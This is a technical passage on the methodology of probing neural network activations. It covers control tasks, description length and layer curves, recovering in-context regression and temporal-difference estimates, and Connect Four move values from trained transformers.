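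The real models in the study are vision models, so the results may not carry over to models of text or games. On rendered scenes, a linear probe decoded objects' positions from the image model DINOv3-B/16 with an R² of 0.91, against 0.66 for its untrained copy. The reverse R², the share of the representation's variance that the positions explain, was 0.19 against 0.02, so the trained and untrained models appear to differ much more clearly on this measure. For the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 × 32, the forward R² was 0.995 and the reverse R² was 0.17. On these scenes, then, positions were no easier to decode from the trained model than from the pixels, and they explained only slightly more of its variance. Both the forward and reverse scores therefore need a raw-input baseline.

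A low reverse R² means that the target does not linearly account for most of the activation's variance, but later layers may still be able to use a direction that encodes it. In the example with 100 coordinates, any later layer could recover z exactly even though the score is 0.02. A network that represents many things at once should have a low reverse R² for each of them, and a single number such as a move's value can never explain a larger share of the variance than the activation's highest-variance direction does. Kutluozen and colleagues found that positions could be decoded better from larger DINOv3 models than from smaller ones, but accounted for a smaller share of the larger models' variance.

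### Control tasks and selectivity

The baselines so far replace the probe's input or compare networks, but Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test the probe itself. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. If "cat" is assigned "verb", every "cat" in the training and test data is labelled a verb. No linguistic rule connects words with these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang applied this test to the first contextual layer of ELMo.

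| Probe for part of speech | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, but by 21.6 points at memorising. A 0.1-point gap is no evidence of nonlinear information in ELMo. The linear probe could also memorise a good deal, scoring 71.2%, far above chance. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain MLP probes, did little to make them more selective, whereas cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy.

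The gap was larger when the probe had to find which other word in the sentence each word depends on. With settings chosen for selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers scored 92.8% and a bilinear probe, the nearest equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 91.0%. The MLP was still less selective (3.0 against 7.9). Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot access some information about sentence structure. That is plausible, but selectivity alone cannot show how much of the 1.8-point gap comes from memorising.

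Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the target. High selectivity does not show this, because a probe that multiplies a by b to get ab memorises nothing and could be highly selective even if the network never computed the product.

Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task because its best solution is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for unfamiliar words, which is nothing like a linguistic task. They prefer to compare a representation with a simpler one on the real labels, as they do with BERT and fastText. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probe, which uses a pretrained language model to produce the labels, reached 74.5% on the control task. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested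 the opposite. A probe's ability to memorise does not show that it did so on the real task.

Control tasks also need to be adapted for value targets. They rely on items, such as words, that recur in the training and test data, but most positions in the middle of a game do not recur. If whole positions were assigned random values, no probe could predict those values on held-out games, so every probe would look selective. Assigning random values to something that does recur, such as the last move, would work better.

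*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers another adaptation. Its probes predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far the reasoning had progressed. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position in the reasoning. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For a game, the equivalent would be to shuffle values among game positions with the same move number.

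### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to search for probe settings that gave high selectivity. Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and a probe helps by predicting them. If the probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct, and large when it is confident and wrong.

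Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the cost of learning one has to count too. In the "online" version of the method, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to send the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation),

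where the sum covers all later labels and each probability comes from the latest probe.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally common classes. The invented figures below compare a real task with a control task.

| Labels sent | Training examples | Real task: bits per label | Real task: total | Control task: bits per label | Control task: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
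| 101–200 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–500 | 200 | 0.2 | 60 | 0.7 | 210 |
| 501–1,000 | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 100 |
| All | | | 300 | | 510 |

The final probes are equally good, so their scores on the last block would not differ. The description lengths differ by 210 bits because the probe learns the real task's pattern from 100 examples but needs several hundred to learn the control task.

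Voita and Titov found such differences in ELMo with a large MLP probe for parts of speech.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels (%) | Accuracy, control labels (%) | Length, real labels (kilobits) | Length, control labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but transmitting the random labels took 75% more bits. A second version of the method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, led to the same conclusion. It also removed unneeded units from the probe, leaving 33 to 75 in each of its later layers for the real labels and 137 to 481 for the random labels. In a separate comparison, the first layer of the trained ELMo gave accuracy only 2.1 points higher than the first layer of a partly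 random ELMo, but its description length was 192 kilobits, compared with 294.

Pimentel and colleagues called for a measure of how easily a component could extract information, and description length is a reasonable one. It also compares linear and nonlinear probes more fairly, since an MLP has to save more bits through better predictions than its training adds. The result still depends on the amount of data, because a large dataset spreads the bits used for learning over more labels. For move values, researchers would have to sort them into classes or have the probe predict a probability distribution.

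### Four patterns in layer curves

A layer curve compares probe scores from different depths of one network. A layer cannot add information about the input to the representation as a whole, but attention can bring information from other tokens into a single token. A rising curve for one token may therefore mean that the token gained information, or that information it already held became easier for the probe to read.

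Plotting the scores of a linear and a nonlinear probe together helps to tell these apart. The table gives invented R² values for probes that predict a move's Q-value from the last token in an eight-layer model.

| Pattern | Linear, layer 2 | Linear, layer 8 | Nonlinear, layer 2 | Nonlinear, layer 8 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rises, nonlinear flat | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Reformatting |
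| Both rise | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Computation, or information from other tokens |
| Both fall | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Information dropped |
| Both flat | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Information carried along |

**When the linear score rises across layers and the nonlinear score stays flat**, the gap between them shrinks, here from 0.68 to 0.03. The nonlinear score at layer 2 shows that the token already held most of the information, so later layers mainly changed its form, as when a layer adds ab to an activation that holds a and b. Changing the form can still take substantial computation. Turning a board into a linearly readable Q-value may be most of the work of evaluating a position, and in that case the nonlinear probe has learned to do at layer 2 what the network does later.

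If the linear and nonlinear probes' scores both rise after layer 2, the last token may have lacked the information at that layer and received it later through attention. Alternatively, the token may already have contained all the moves, but the nonlinear probe was too weak to compute the Q-value from them, and later layers computed it. Probing the other tokens can help distinguish these cases. If the value is readable at an earlier token in layer 4 and at the last token from layer 5, attention probably moved it. If the value isn't readable at any single token before layer 5, computation is more likely, although a probe that combines several tokens might still find it earlier.

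In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes of single activations predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with only 31.9% accuracy. A probe that used attention to combine activations from many tokens reached 88.0%. The curve for one token can therefore be low even when the model holds the information elsewhere.

Acharya and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for a word's last letter, a linear probe's accuracy at the final token rose twice. The first rise came about a tenth of the way through the network and was similar in models of all sizes. The second came after the halfway point and was much stronger in larger models. In the largest models, the last letter ended up more readable at the final token than at the word's own tokens. Acharya and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this came from computation, from combining the word's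 tokens or from a change of format. A nonlinear probe would have helped them check for a change of format.

A value that becomes readable may also be a by-product of copying. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examines arithmetic problems in which, before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe could read an intermediate result 64% of the time. Swapping only the directions that held a copied digit changed the written result in 96% of problem pairs, while swapping the directions for the result, with the copied digit's contribution removed, changed it in only 2%.

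**If both scores fall** in later layers, the simplest explanation is that those layers have overwritten the information or are doing other work, such as choosing the next token. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports a falling linear score in six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe for a running count was most exact in early layers, where it matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time. By the last layer, its accuracy had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points. That drop alone doesn't show that the information was lost. If a nonlinear probe's score had stayed level, the explanation would be that the information had changed from a linear form to a nonlinear one, the reverse of the first pattern. Lee and colleagues regard it as an open problem why linear probes generally do best in middle layers.

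**If the linear and nonlinear scores both stay flat across layers**, the information may have been there from the start and stayed in the residual stream. In Acharya and colleagues' models, about 73% of the above-baseline signal for a word's last letter was already in the token's initial vector. The raw-input baseline is especially useful in this case. For example, if the linear score stays at 0.20, the nonlinear score stays at 0.70, and a nonlinear probe of the raw moves also scores 0.70, there is no evidence that the network's processing made the information easier to decode.

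A curve can also be flat because the task is too easy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports AUCs near 1 at every depth of GPT-2 and BERT on one dataset, which made the choice of layer look irrelevant. On a harder dataset, the best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 points higher than the last.

Because the residual stream carries information forward, a probe can score highly at layer 20 by reading information that an earlier layer produced. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the probe's output rises most steeply, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on the difference between successive activations, hₗ₊₁ − hₗ, which is what one layer adds. This tests a layer's contribution more directly, but a layer can also add a second copy of information that was already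 in the stream.

Information can also stay readable after the network has finished using it. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had models solve nested true-or-false expressions step by step. For each step, they measured how few random dimensions were enough to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones. The cases were easiest to separate just before the model wrote the step's result, harder soon afterwards, and easier again when the model reused the result. Trained linear probes kept a high accuracy throughout. These changes are across tokens, not layers, but they show that probe accuracy can stay level while the layout of the information changes greatly.

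### What else can change a layer curve

Differences in the scale of activations can produce a rising curve with no change in information. Many linear probes use a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the squared length of the weight vector to the error. Suppose the target t has mean 0 and variance 1, and a layer holds it perfectly as h = st, where s is the scale. The best weight under the penalty is s ÷ (s² + λ), which gives

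R² = 1 − (λ ÷ (s² + λ))².

With a penalty of λ = 1, R² rises from 0.36 at s = 0.5 to 0.75 at s = 1 and 0.96 at s = 2, even though every layer holds the same information and Pearson's r is 1 throughout. Without the penalty, R² would be 1 at every scale, so a fixed penalty removes the stability under changes of coordinates that Lee and Kondor value in linear probes.

With a fixed penalty, Kutluozen and colleagues' probes of the untrained DINOv3-B/16 had an R² of 0.33. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the R² to 0.66, because the untrained network's activations had far less variance and the fixed penalty had kept the probes' weights too small. The trained model's R² rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, so the apparent benefit of training fell from 0.55 to 0.25. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) adjusts the range of penalties to each layer's scale to account for such differences.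 It also finds that a strong penalty can prevent a probe from distinguishing values that lie close together, such as neighbouring counts, because this requires large weights.

An MLP usually needs more examples than a linear probe, so a small dataset can shrink the gap between their scores or even reverse it. In one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, the MLP scored 0.517 and the linear probe 0.572. An MLP with enough hidden units can copy a linear probe, so a lower MLP score is a sign of overfitting or poor training, not of information that only a linear probe can reach. Researchers can check whether the gap has settled by training both probes on increasing amounts of data. They should also keep related examples together when they split the data. Acharya and colleagues never let the same word appear in both training and test sets, and positions from the same game should likewise stay in the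 same set.

Layers also differ in how easily a probe can memorise from them. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so the probe may have done better there by recognising individual words. Accuracy differences this small can also come from the random seed used in training. With a large MLP probe, Voita and Titov found that accuracy was 0.17 points higher on the first layer with one seed and 0.10 points higher on the second with another, while the first layer had the shorter description length every time.

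Choosing the best layer after seeing all the test scores inflates the reported score. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70% at each of 32 layers, and each layer has its own test set of 500 cases. Chance alone would raise the best of the 32 scores to about 74% on average. Real layers usually share a test set and have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. Acharya and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Reporting the highest score across layers instead would have raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. An increase of that size matters little when a score is far above its baselines, but it can create a small gap between linear and nonlinear probes if only one of them is scored at its best layer.

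## Models that learn from examples: recovering regression weights

In-context linear regression suits probing well. The researcher draws the weights w for each prompt, so they know the task parameter exactly. Textbook formulas also exist for the quantities a learner might compute while estimating the weights. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find those quantities in a trained model's activations.

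### The moment vector and the weights

Akyürek and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer with 512-dimensional activations on prompts of 40 examples. They drew the weight vector w and every input x from standard normal distributions and set y = w·x without noise. Each x and each y had its own token. With eight-dimensional inputs, the model's predictions were within 0.01 squared error of those of least squares at almost every prompt length. Before the eighth example, when many weight vectors fit the data, its predictions matched those of the shortest one that fits. With noisy data, they matched those of ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty.

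The model therefore behaves much like least squares, whose solution is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X has one example per row and Y lists the outputs. XᵀY, the moment vector, is the sum of each x multiplied by its y. Akyürek and colleagues probed for XᵀY and for w in problems with four-number inputs. They did not know which token would hold either quantity, so they let the probe learn where to look:

α = softmax(s)

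v̂ = F(Σₜ αₜWhₜ).

Here hₜ is the activation of token t, s holds one learned score per position, W is a learned matrix, and F is either a linear layer or an MLP with 512 hidden units. The scores are the same for every prompt, so the probe is linear when F is linear. Each combination of layer, target and number of examples had its own probe.

The moment vector became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. The MLP probe beat the linear one for both targets, so Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the model encodes both nonlinearly. The probes mostly read the token of the latest y, but after four examples they spread their attention evenly over the later y tokens. This makes sense for the weights, because four noiseless examples determine w and every later token could hold the same answer.

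As a control, the researchers trained another transformer on prompts in which w was always a list of ones, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples. They then gave it prompts with random weights. Probes of this model did significantly worse, so the probes' success on the main model depends on its training on varied tasks. But this control is easy to beat, because the control model can predict y by adding up the coordinates of x, and training did not require it to combine each x with its y.

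The probes also failed at the input layer, which Akyürek and colleagues take as a sign that success at later layers is not trivial. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe averages the tokens before applying F, and each token at the input layer holds either an x or a y. The average doesn't preserve which y belonged to which x, so with two or more examples no choice of F could recover XᵀY exactly. An MLP applied to the concatenated input tokens would be a fairer baseline.

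### A division that a linear probe cannot do

With one-number inputs, the least-squares formula becomes

w = Σxy ÷ Σx².

Suppose an activation holds both sums, each in its own coordinate. The table shows four prompts, each repeating a single example twice.

| Example, given twice | Σxy | Σx² | w | Best linear prediction of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| x = 1, y = −2 | −4 | 2 | −2 | −1.25 |
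| x = 2, y = 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| x = 2, y = −1 | −4 | 8 | −0.5 | −1.25 |

A linear probe can multiply Σxy by a constant, but it cannot divide Σxy by Σx². The best constant is 0.3125, which gives an R² of 0.74. A nonlinear probe can learn the division and get all four cases right, even though the activation contains only the two sums.

The gap between linear and nonlinear probes should be widest in short prompts. If x and w come from standard normal distributions, the best linear prediction of w from the two sums has an R² of n ÷ (n + 2) after n examples, which is 0.33 after one example, 0.83 after ten and 0.95 after forty. As examples accumulate, Σx² varies less relative to its size, so dividing by it becomes more like dividing by a constant. For inputs with d numbers, the R² for predicting w from the moment vector XᵀY is n ÷ (n + d + 1). With four-number inputs and forty examples,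 a linear probe could thus score 0.89 for the weights on an activation that held only XᵀY. Reported linear scores for w should therefore be compared with this baseline.

The division could explain why Akyürek and colleagues' linear probe did worse on the weights, but not why it also did worse on the moment vector, which a linear probe would read perfectly if the model stored it directly. One possibility is that the model stores an estimate of w instead. In one dimension, Σxy = w × Σx², so recovering the moment would then require a multiplication. The results would also fit a model that encodes both quantities nonlinearly, or a probe that does part of the computation for either one.

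A linear probe is enough once the network has done the division itself. Akyürek and colleagues show that a transformer's layer normalisation can do this division. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If two coordinates hold V and −V and the others are much smaller, the standard deviation is proportional to V, so the step divides the other coordinates by a constant multiple of V.

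Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, uses this trick to construct a two-layer transformer that fits a line with an intercept. The line's slope is C ÷ V, where C is the covariance of x and y and V is the variance of x. Hagiwara then trained ten transformers of the same size to output the least-squares prediction, and checked whether their second normalisation step divided by something proportional to V. In two of the ten, the correlation with 1/V was above 0.9. The model with the highest correlation, 0.99, had a test error of 0.000109, while a model with a correlation of 0.35 had a slightly lower error of 0.000095. Even models with four numbers per activation seem to reach the same predictions in different ways, so a probe result from one training run may not hold for the next.

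### From the order of layers to an algorithm

Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can estimate w by either of two standard methods, either by gradient descent, which improves the estimate in small steps, or by updating the exact ridge solution one example at a time. The proofs are by construction, so they show that suitable transformer parameters exist but not that training finds them. In both constructions, moment information appears before w. The researchers cite as a similarity that the trained model follows the same order, with moment information at layer 7 and w at layer 12.

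The order is weak evidence for either method. Both would produce it, so it does not favour one over the other. A model that used neither could also show it, because w is a more complicated function of the examples than XᵀY is, and a probe of limited power would need the network to do more of the computation before it could read w. The rise at layer 12 is ambiguous in the same way as any rising layer curve.

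A sharper test would look for an algorithm's intermediate estimates. Gradient descent from zero with step size η gives, in one dimension,

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + η(Σxy − wₖΣx²).

With η = 0.1, the estimate after one step is 0.4 for both the w = 2 and w = 0.5 prompts in the table, since both have Σxy = 4. After two steps it is 0.72 for the first prompt and 0.48 for the second. A model that took one such step per layer would represent these estimates at successive layers, and a probe that found the whole sequence would be much better evidence of gradient descent than the order of two targets. The model's output alone does not show whether it takes these steps. Hagiwara's best model had a test error of 0.000058, compared with 0.000061 for four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size.

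The model's depth also matters. In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares.

It is also possible for a model to predict well without ever computing w. After one step of gradient descent from zero, the prediction for a new input x is

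η(Σxᵢyᵢ)·x = ηΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x).

The left side computes a weight vector first. The right side only compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier outputs in proportion to how well they match, which is close to what an attention head does. Both sides give the same predictions, but a probe for the weights could succeed on a model that computes the left side and fail on one that computes the right. Failure to find w is therefore poor evidence that a model has not learned the task. Akyürek and colleagues also found that when each input had eight numbers and the model had seen fewer than eight examples, its predictions were not quite linear in the new input, so no weight vector describes them exactly and the least-squares weights are only an approximate target.

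### Linear probes for representations and predictions

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, chose targets that are more likely to be linearly readable. In their task, y = w·Φ(x) plus noise, where Φ is a fixed neural network with one to four layers and w changes from prompt to prompt. The best strategy is to compute Φ(x) and then run ridge regression on it. A 12-layer transformer with 256 numbers per activation came close to the best possible error. They fitted linear probes to the activations of single tokens at every layer, using 2,560 prompts with 256 kept for testing, and repeated the procedure three times.

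| Target | Token | Probe error across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(x) | x | Falls, then rises; lowest between layers 1 and 5, later for deeper Φ |
| Φ(x) | The y that follows | Falls, then rises; lowest around layers 5 and 6, and higher than at x |
| Ridge prediction of y | x | Falls all the way |

This fits a transformer that Guo and colleagues construct in a proof. Its lower layers compute Φ(x) and copy it to the next token, and its upper layers do the regression. In one run with a four-layer Φ, the representation appeared at layer 5 and its copy at layer 6, and the prediction began to improve from layer 7. The later rise in probe error for Φ(x) is harder to interpret without a nonlinear probe.

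Linear probes work here partly because they target the prediction and Φ(x). The output map is linear, so an accurate prediction must be linearly readable at the last layer. A linear form of Φ(x) is also convenient for the regression that follows. Neither reason applies to the weights w, which Guo and colleagues did not probe for.

Their control fits the same probe to the raw input x. This is useful for Φ(x), because a shallow network's output is partly a linear function of its input, and the control measures how much. For the ridge prediction, the control is no better than a constant guess, because x alone carries no information about w, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A stronger baseline would be a crude prediction from the earlier examples, such as one step of gradient descent.

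Guo and colleagues found better evidence for the division of labour by keeping only layers 5 to 12 of a trained model. They froze these layers and trained a small new input stage to feed them ordinary linear regression problems, without Φ. With one transformer layer as the input stage, the combined model was nearly optimal. A one-layer transformer trained alone had an error of 1.01, about as bad as always predicting zero. Most of the learning from examples must therefore happen in the upper layers.

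Evidence from a model used in practice is less clear. TabPFN v2 is a transformer that predicts missing entries in a table from its other rows. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, gave it tables generated by z = αx + βy and probed for α and β. When they pooled activations from separate tables, the probes did badly even on their training data. They then combined many tables into one, with an extra column identifying which pair of coefficients applied to each row. With this setup the probes did well, and R² jumped at layer 6.

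A probe in the combined table could succeed by recognising which group a row belongs to and recalling that group's coefficients. Control tasks are meant to catch this kind of memorising. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar suspect that the probes rely on such group signatures, and testing on coefficient pairs absent from the probe's training data would show whether they do. They also found that R² fell as they added hidden layers to the probe, and took this as evidence of a linear code. The drop is compatible with a linear code, but overfitting or poor training is a more likely explanation.

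### Failures outside the training range

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) argue in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* that transformers do not learn linear regression at all. They trained more than 30 models, with up to 18 layers, on functions f(x) = ax + b. In the runs below, a, b and x came from standard normal distributions during training, and the test functions had a wider spread.

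| Standard deviation of a and b at test | Squared error, 12-layer model | Squared error, always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 199.3 |

Least squares has no error on any of these, because the data contain no noise and two points determine a line. At a standard deviation of 10, even averaging the outputs of the three nearest examples gave an error of about 4, far lower than the transformer's. Naim and colleagues found that their models' outputs levelled off at "boundary values", often near the largest and smallest values in training. Training on a wider range moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) raise the same objection in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, using out-of-distribution tests.

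These failures rule out an exact, general method but not an approximate one. The networks that Akyürek and colleagues constructed multiply two numbers using the curvature of GELU, a smooth nonlinearity, which approximates a product only when its inputs are close to zero. A trained network that used this trick would track least squares within its training range and go wrong beyond it. Liu, Grogan and colleagues, in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, found that transformers' squared error on least squares stops improving at around 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude worse than gradient descent, and that they have trouble learning precise multiplication. Both findings would fit an approximate algorithm. However, an algorithm that works only within the training range is difficult to distinguish from a smooth function fitted to that range. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least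 Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) cautions that it remains unclear whether claims about algorithms in simplified models carry over to standard transformers.

Testing probes on weights outside the model's training range could help show where the model fails. If a probe's estimate of w kept growing with the true weights while the model's output levelled off, the limit would lie in the steps that turn the weights into a prediction. If both levelled off together, the limit would more likely lie in the estimation of w, although a probe can also fail outside its own training range.

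### Estimating values in context

A model can learn values from examples in much the same way as regression weights. In policy evaluation, the prompt lists moves that an agent made under a fixed policy, with their rewards, and the model has to estimate the value of a state. Let φ be a list of features of a state, φ′ the features of the state that follows, and w·φ the estimated value. One step of temporal-difference learning on the whole prompt is

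wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + α(b − Awₖ),

where α is the step size, b is the average of φ times the reward, and A is the average of φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ. With γ = 0, this is gradient descent for a regression of rewards on features, and b is the moment vector divided by the number of examples.

Most of what researchers know about this case comes from constructions and proofs. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer in which each layer performs one such step, and finds that training on policy evaluation can produce this behaviour. Its proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such weights can be a global optimum of a training objective. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with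 Chain of Thought* (2026), the model performs one step per generated token instead of one per layer. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) extends the theory to Q-learning, where the agent must also choose its actions.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, construct a version with ordinary softmax attention. They prove that its estimates approach the true values as the number of layers and the prompt length grow, provided that each state attends mostly to examples of itself. With γ = 0.9, at least 95% of its attention must go to those examples. They also trained three-layer models, whose matrices came to resemble the constructed ones, with the expected signs for the reward, the next state's value and the current value. But they had fixed part of the matrices' structure in advance, and they compared only weights and did not probe activations.

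In this construction, one coordinate of each token holds the current value estimate for that token's state, so a linear probe should be able to recover it at every layer. The probe's target at a given layer should be the estimate after that many update steps, which can be far from the true value. In an example with four states, A₁ and A₂ lead to B-states, and B₁ and B₂ lead back to A-states. Moves from an A-state earn a reward of 1, and other moves earn nothing. With γ = 0.9 and a full update at each step, the estimates are as follows.

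| States | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.81 | 5.26 |
| B₁, B₂ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.74 |

In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Zhao, Mo and colleagues study how large a state a model needs to reproduce every column of such a table except the last. In this example, each step adds something either to both A-states or to both B-states, so two numbers are enough, with a linear decoder that turns them into four values. In general, step j + 1 adds (γP)ʲr, where P holds the transition probabilities and r the rewards. The number of linearly independent vectors among the first L of these additions is called the Krylov dimension. Zhao and colleagues prove that it equals the number of context tokens needed to reproduce the first L estimates, if the same linear decoder is used at every step.

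Every addition is an output of the decoder D, so it lies in the span of D's columns, and m columns span at most m independent directions. This sets a minimum for m, and the other half of the proof is a construction that reaches it. On tasks with 24 states and a Krylov dimension of 12, one compression method had an error of 0.86 with 11 tokens and essentially none with 12. With fewer tokens than the Krylov dimension, the best achievable worst-case error can shrink slowly as tokens are added. When γ = 0.99, doubling a small number of tokens only roughly halves this error.

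This does not directly limit linear probes, because Zhao and colleagues' decoder can differ from task to task, while a probe has to use the same weights for all tasks. A probe may therefore need enough dimensions to cover the additions from every task, up to one for each state. Nonlinear decoding does not save much memory either. For n states and Krylov dimension k, the construction stores about 2nk numbers, and Zhao and colleagues prove for a broad class of tasks that any continuous encoding needs at least nk + k, whatever the decoder.

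Training did not produce the compact form. When Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to compress the estimates, the error levelled off between 0.50 and 0.63, even with 24 tokens, where the constructed versions reached 0.10 and 0.03. In a separate experiment, they trained only the update rule and scored it on its estimate after 30 steps. On new tasks, the learned rule's estimates were within 0.04 of those from temporal-difference learning at step 30 but differed by as much as 0.63 at earlier steps, because different step sizes lead to the same final values. A probe for the textbook estimates could fail on such a model even though the model evaluates states accurately by a closely related method.

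## Models trained on Connect Four games: recovering move values

Most of what researchers know about how models estimate values in context comes from constructions and proofs, but Chen and colleagues probed trained models. They trained transformers on lists of Connect Four moves, without the values the players had used to choose those moves, and tested whether the activations contained the values. Nonlinear probes recovered them much better than linear ones, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models may represent the values nonlinearly. The gap is large and repeatable, but what it reveals about the models is less clear, because a nonlinear probe might have computed the values from the position.

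### Two sources of move values

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. Chen and colleagues generated games with two kinds of computer player.

Some players used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the Q-value of each move. The network was small, with one convolutional layer followed by a few fully connected ones. It took the board as input and output seven Q-values, one per column. After each move and the opponent's reply, training pushed the estimate for that move towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), which shrinks the temporal-difference error. The player moved at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the column with the highest Q-value. Chen and colleagues trained nine pairs of these players for a million games per pair and kept the last 111,000 games from each, about a million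 in total.

The other players used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates move values by playing games out. In each trial, or rollout, the program starts at the current position and follows its tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that have done well or that it has rarely tried. It adds a new position to the tree, plays on from there to the end of the game, and records the result for every move on the path. A move's value is its win rate, so a column that won 18 of 30 rollouts has a value of 0.6. These players also played a million games, running 100 rollouts per turn and choosing the column with the highest value.

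Chen and colleagues wrote out each game in two ways, as the coordinates of each disc (42 possible tokens) and as the column of each disc (7 possible tokens). They trained twelve 8-layer transformers to predict the next token, three for each combination of player and coding. Each probe took the activation from which a model predicts the next move, and its target was the list of seven values that the player used to choose that move. Full columns had a recorded value of 0.

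### Squared error by layer

The table gives the probes' mean squared error on test positions, averaged over the three models in each setting. The last column is for probes trained on random numbers instead of activations.

| Values and coding | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values, coordinates | Linear | 529 | 494 | 470 | 468 | 1,307 |
| Q-values, coordinates | Nonlinear | 514 | 362 | 329 | 329 | 1,225 |
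| Q-values, columns | Linear | 496 | 475 | 463 | 462 | 1,307 |
| Q-values, columns | Nonlinear | 494 | 396 | 341 | 349 | 1,225 |
| Search values, coordinates | Linear | 0.0419 | 0.0323 | 0.0273 | 0.0272 | 1.41 |
| Search values, coordinates | Nonlinear | 0.0411 | 0.0206 | 0.0191 | 0.0191 | 1.43 |
| Search values, columns | Linear | 0.0420 | 0.0341 | 0.0297 | 0.0261 | 1.41 |
| Search values, columns | Nonlinear | 0.0416 | 0.0269 | 0.0205 | 0.0195 | 1.43 |

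With coordinates, the linear probe's lowest error for Q-values was 466, at layer 6, and the nonlinear probe's was 327, at layer 5. Errors are much larger for Q-values than for search values because the scales differ. Search values lie between 0 and 1, while Q-learning tends to overestimate values.

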